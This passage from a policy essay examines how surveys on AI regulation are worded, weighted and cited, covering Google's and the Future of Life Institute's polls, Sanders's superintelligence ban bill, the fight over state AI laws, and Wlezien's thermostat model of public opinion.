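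Americans preferred innovation by 53% to 44%. But in the same survey, 58% said that technology companies were introducing AI irresponsibly, and 36% said responsibly. At least 11% therefore chose innovation while thinking that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. A company can't cite the first answer as approval of its conduct when most respondents to its own survey said that technology companies were acting irresponsibly.

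Google also reports that 74% of respondents are confident in technology companies to oversee AI, but more than half of them (39% of all respondents) had only "some confidence". In the United States, the total counted the same way was 48%, and 50% had little or no confidence. Even fewer Americans (31%) had confidence in their government, so the result doesn't show that they would prefer officials to oversee AI.

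### What the pollsters disclosed

The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, requires members to disclose how they carried out a survey. They must name the sponsor and give the exact wording of the questions, including any earlier ones that might have influenced the answers. They must also state how they found respondents, when they interviewed them, how they weighted the answers and how precise the results are. If respondents opted into the sample, members may report a measure of precision only if they explain the statistical model behind it.

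| What the pollster should disclose | Future of Life Institute's survey | Google's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Definitions, options and answer scales, on summary slides | Wording and answers for each country |
| How it found people | Text messages and a panel | Online panels and visitors to websites; a probability panel in the United States |
| Traits used for weighting | None named | Gender, age, region and, where available, education; several more in the United States |
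| Precision | ±2.2 points | ±5.3 points in most countries; ±3.2 in the United States |

The Google survey meets most of these requirements, but the Future of Life Institute's meets only some. Bryson Gillette says it selected all respondents at random, but doesn't say what it selected them from, how many came from the panel or whether panel members had volunteered to join. Its margin of error of 2.2 points is correct for a simple random sample of 2,000 but makes no allowance for weighting.

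Ipsos states that margins of error don't apply to its online samples outside the United States, and gives a "credibility interval" instead. It seems to have miscalculated this interval. Ipsos starts with 3.8 points and reports that weighting multiplied the variance by 1.5, which should widen the interval by the square root of 1.5, to about 4.7, but it appears to have added 1.5 to 3.8 to get 5.3. The error is harmless because it makes the survey look less precise, and readers can spot it only because Ipsos published the figures.

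Good disclosure doesn't make up for a badly chosen question. Google's survey is the more transparent of the two, but its question about industries is further from the claim Google bases on it.

### From general worry to a particular bill

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Senator Bernie Sanders uses a Quinnipiac poll to argue for a national moratorium on new data centres. He cites findings that 55% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good, that 74% think the government isn't doing enough to regulate it, and that 65% oppose new data centres in their community. None of these findings is about a national moratorium. The last comes closest, but someone can oppose a data centre in their own community without objecting to one in another state.

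Opposition to data centres also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels. When the choice was between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no data centres, 57% chose no data centres and 21% chose to allow them. When the data centres came with safety rules and help for workers, 38% chose no data centres and 47% chose to allow them.

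Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* describes a similar pattern. A call to build data centres in a way that protects consumers beat an argument for building more of them by 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction beat it by only 4. But some people who want regulated data centres might support Sanders's moratorium, because it would end once national safeguards were in place.

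A pollster did ask about the policy in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, the polling firm Data for Progress put the proposal to over 1,300 likely voters in September 2026, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

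That is much better evidence for the bill than a poll showing that people are worried. But the 68% combines support for the temporary pause and the permanent ban, so it doesn't show how many people want only the pause.

The bill's definition of superintelligence may also be broader than voters expect. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That would probably include the expert-level AI in Bryson Gillette's poll, and only 17% of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it. Even for superhuman AI, the figure was 30%. Many respondents chose the option to wait until AI was safe, so support for a permanent ban probably depends heavily on whether a poll offers that option.

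In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for a ban on more powerful AI depended on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, even though the ban would last only until research proved the systems safe. Supporters and opponents of the bill could therefore each cite one of these results to claim that most voters agree with them.

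The first comparison is closer to the choice Congress faces if the only alternative to the bill is doing nothing, and the second is closer if there is a rival bill with mandatory standards. Cappelletti reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. The AI Policy Institute has its own stake in which comparison matters more, since its *New Polling* describes the institute's mission as educating people about the "urgent need for public oversight of AI".

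Some figures that politicians quote are too high to help anyone choose a bill. Digital Today reports that Sanders, citing Gallup, said 97% of Americans want AI safety regulation. If that is right and 25% oppose the superintelligence bill, at least 22% want regulation but not this bill. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different polls, but a near-unanimous majority must include many people who disagree about what to do.

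### The fight over state laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI, first through a budget bill and later through the annual defence bill. Opponents used several polls against them.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* contains the most direct question. YouGov asked 763 voters whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating AI for ten years". The question described the policy under debate and gave no arguments for either side.

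Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films and apps for parents, had a poll done on a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The group opposed the proposal, and *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* mentions that it had led 77 organisations in calling on Congress to reject it. According to *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws*, 50% of Republicans opposed the provision when asked about the policy itself. But 68% agreed with a statement that included an argument, that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because doing so could weaken protections for children online. The 68% figure is better evidence that the argument about children persuades Republicans than of how many had already rejected the policy.

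*National AI Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports a November 2025 survey of 2,257 likely voters. The table compares two of its questions with one from the AI Policy Institute.

| Choice offered | Against state laws | For state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress: whether states may make their own AI laws | 35% | 52% |
| Demand Progress: one national standard, or a national minimum that states can add to | 34% | 53% |
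| AI Policy Institute: bar states, let them act until Congress does, or let them act indefinitely | 16% | 50% until Congress acts, 20% indefinitely |

Both sides could claim the 50% in the last row. The AI Policy Institute adds it to the 20% and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors that campaigns for a single national framework, could add it to the 16% and say that 66% accept federal law replacing state laws. Both sums are correct, but only the 16% would bar states from acting while Congress has passed no law, as the 2025 budget proposal would have done.

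Naming a bill's supporters may also change the answers. In Demand Progress's survey, Democrats favoured letting states make their own laws by 57% to 30%. When told that Donald Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill to stop states from doing so, 71% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it and 14% wanted them to support it. The two questions are different, but Democrats may have been reacting partly to Trump.

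Demand Progress told respondents that supporters of the bill saw AI progress as essential to national security and believed the bill would increase innovation and growth. Those claims could be true even if most voters disagreed, so supporters didn't need to claim that the bill was popular.

Campaigners for driverless cars also rely on polls. GrowSF found that 67% of San Franciscans support autonomous vehicles, which is good evidence against the claim that residents want them gone. The finding doesn't show whether residents want the state or the city to regulate the cars, or how many cars they would accept on their streets.

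### How much weight officials should give polls

Officials who ignore polls still have to guess what voters want, and they often guess badly. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared American state politicians' beliefs about opinion in their districts with survey estimates in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018). In 2012 and 2014, politicians from both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. Broockman and Skovron suggest this may be partly because Republican voters contact politicians more often.

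Legislators could similarly misjudge opinion on AI if they hear mostly from companies and committed campaigners. The study covered subjects such as health care and same-sex marriage, so we can't tell from it whether they would overestimate or underestimate support for regulating AI. But it does show that the messages legislators receive are a poor substitute for a survey of public opinion.

Some majorities also last long enough to deserve attention. Verasight found 67% support for a pause in summer 2025, and Bryson Gillette found 64% that autumn. A year later, 68% supported Sanders and Casar's combination of a pause and a ban. On a narrower policy, the University of Maryland found that 80% wanted labels on all publicly shared deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI). That share had changed by only a few points since 2024.

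If legislators disregard majorities like these, organised interests will have more influence over the result. Sanders says the AI industry has spent more than $185 million to prevent regulation. In Demand Progress's survey, 78% thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, and 6% thought they had too little. Demand Progress campaigns against corporate power, but its choice of words alone is unlikely to explain a 72-point gap.

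The strongest reason for caution is that respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause or stricter rules, and don't have to choose between bills. A legislator could cite the 73% who want heavy regulation to justify voting for safety tests, a licensing agency or a ban, or to justify voting against any of these because she preferred another.

Demand for regulation can also change because the law has changed. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that when people say whether they want more or less of a policy, they are comparing what they want with what they have:

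R = P* − P

Here P* is the amount of policy a person wants, P is the amount the government provides, and R is how much more the person wants. Suppose a woman wants AI rules with a strictness of 6 out of 10, and the current rules are at 3. She tells a pollster she wants more regulation. If Congress then passes a law that raises the strictness to 7, she will say she wants less, although she still wants 6. Wlezien found this kind of response in American opinion on government spending. When defence spending rose, for instance, public support for further increases fell.

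A poll showing that 66% want more regulation doesn't show how much more they want. If the figure fell to 40% after Congress passed a strict law, an AI company might announce that the public regretted the law, when the figure had fallen because voters got the regulation they wanted.

Public opinion works like a thermostat only if people notice what the government has done. Few Americans are likely to follow the details of AI law, so many may keep asking for more regulation even after they have got the amount they wanted. A pollster could test this by describing the current rules to a random half of the sample, then asking everyone whether the rules go far enough.

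### Whose opinion counts across borders

The people most affected by a robotaxi live in the city where it drives, so a pollster knows whom to ask. But an AI agent built in California may book flights for someone in Lagos or break into a company in Berlin. The Future of Life Institute surveyed only Americans, but a US pause would also affect people in other countries who use American AI or could be harmed by it.

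Google's 21-country average includes more of these people, but it gives Ireland as much weight as India. Weighting by adult population would lower the share choosing innovation from 58% to about 54%, because India has nearly half of the 21 countries' adults and most Indian respondents chose protecting industries. That figure depends on how well an online sample represents India, and neither survey included China.

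There is also no world government to act on such an average. Governments answer to their own voters, so an American poll can give Congress a reason to seek an international agreement. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the superintelligence bill would require this. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating with allies on AI standards and 26% were opposed. This shows that Americans are open to negotiating, but not that people in India or Nigeria would accept the resulting agreement.

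People in other countries may not want the US government to decide for them either. Stanford HAI reports that across 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. An American company could follow every rule American voters wanted and still have to persuade most of its foreign users that someone they trust had checked its models.
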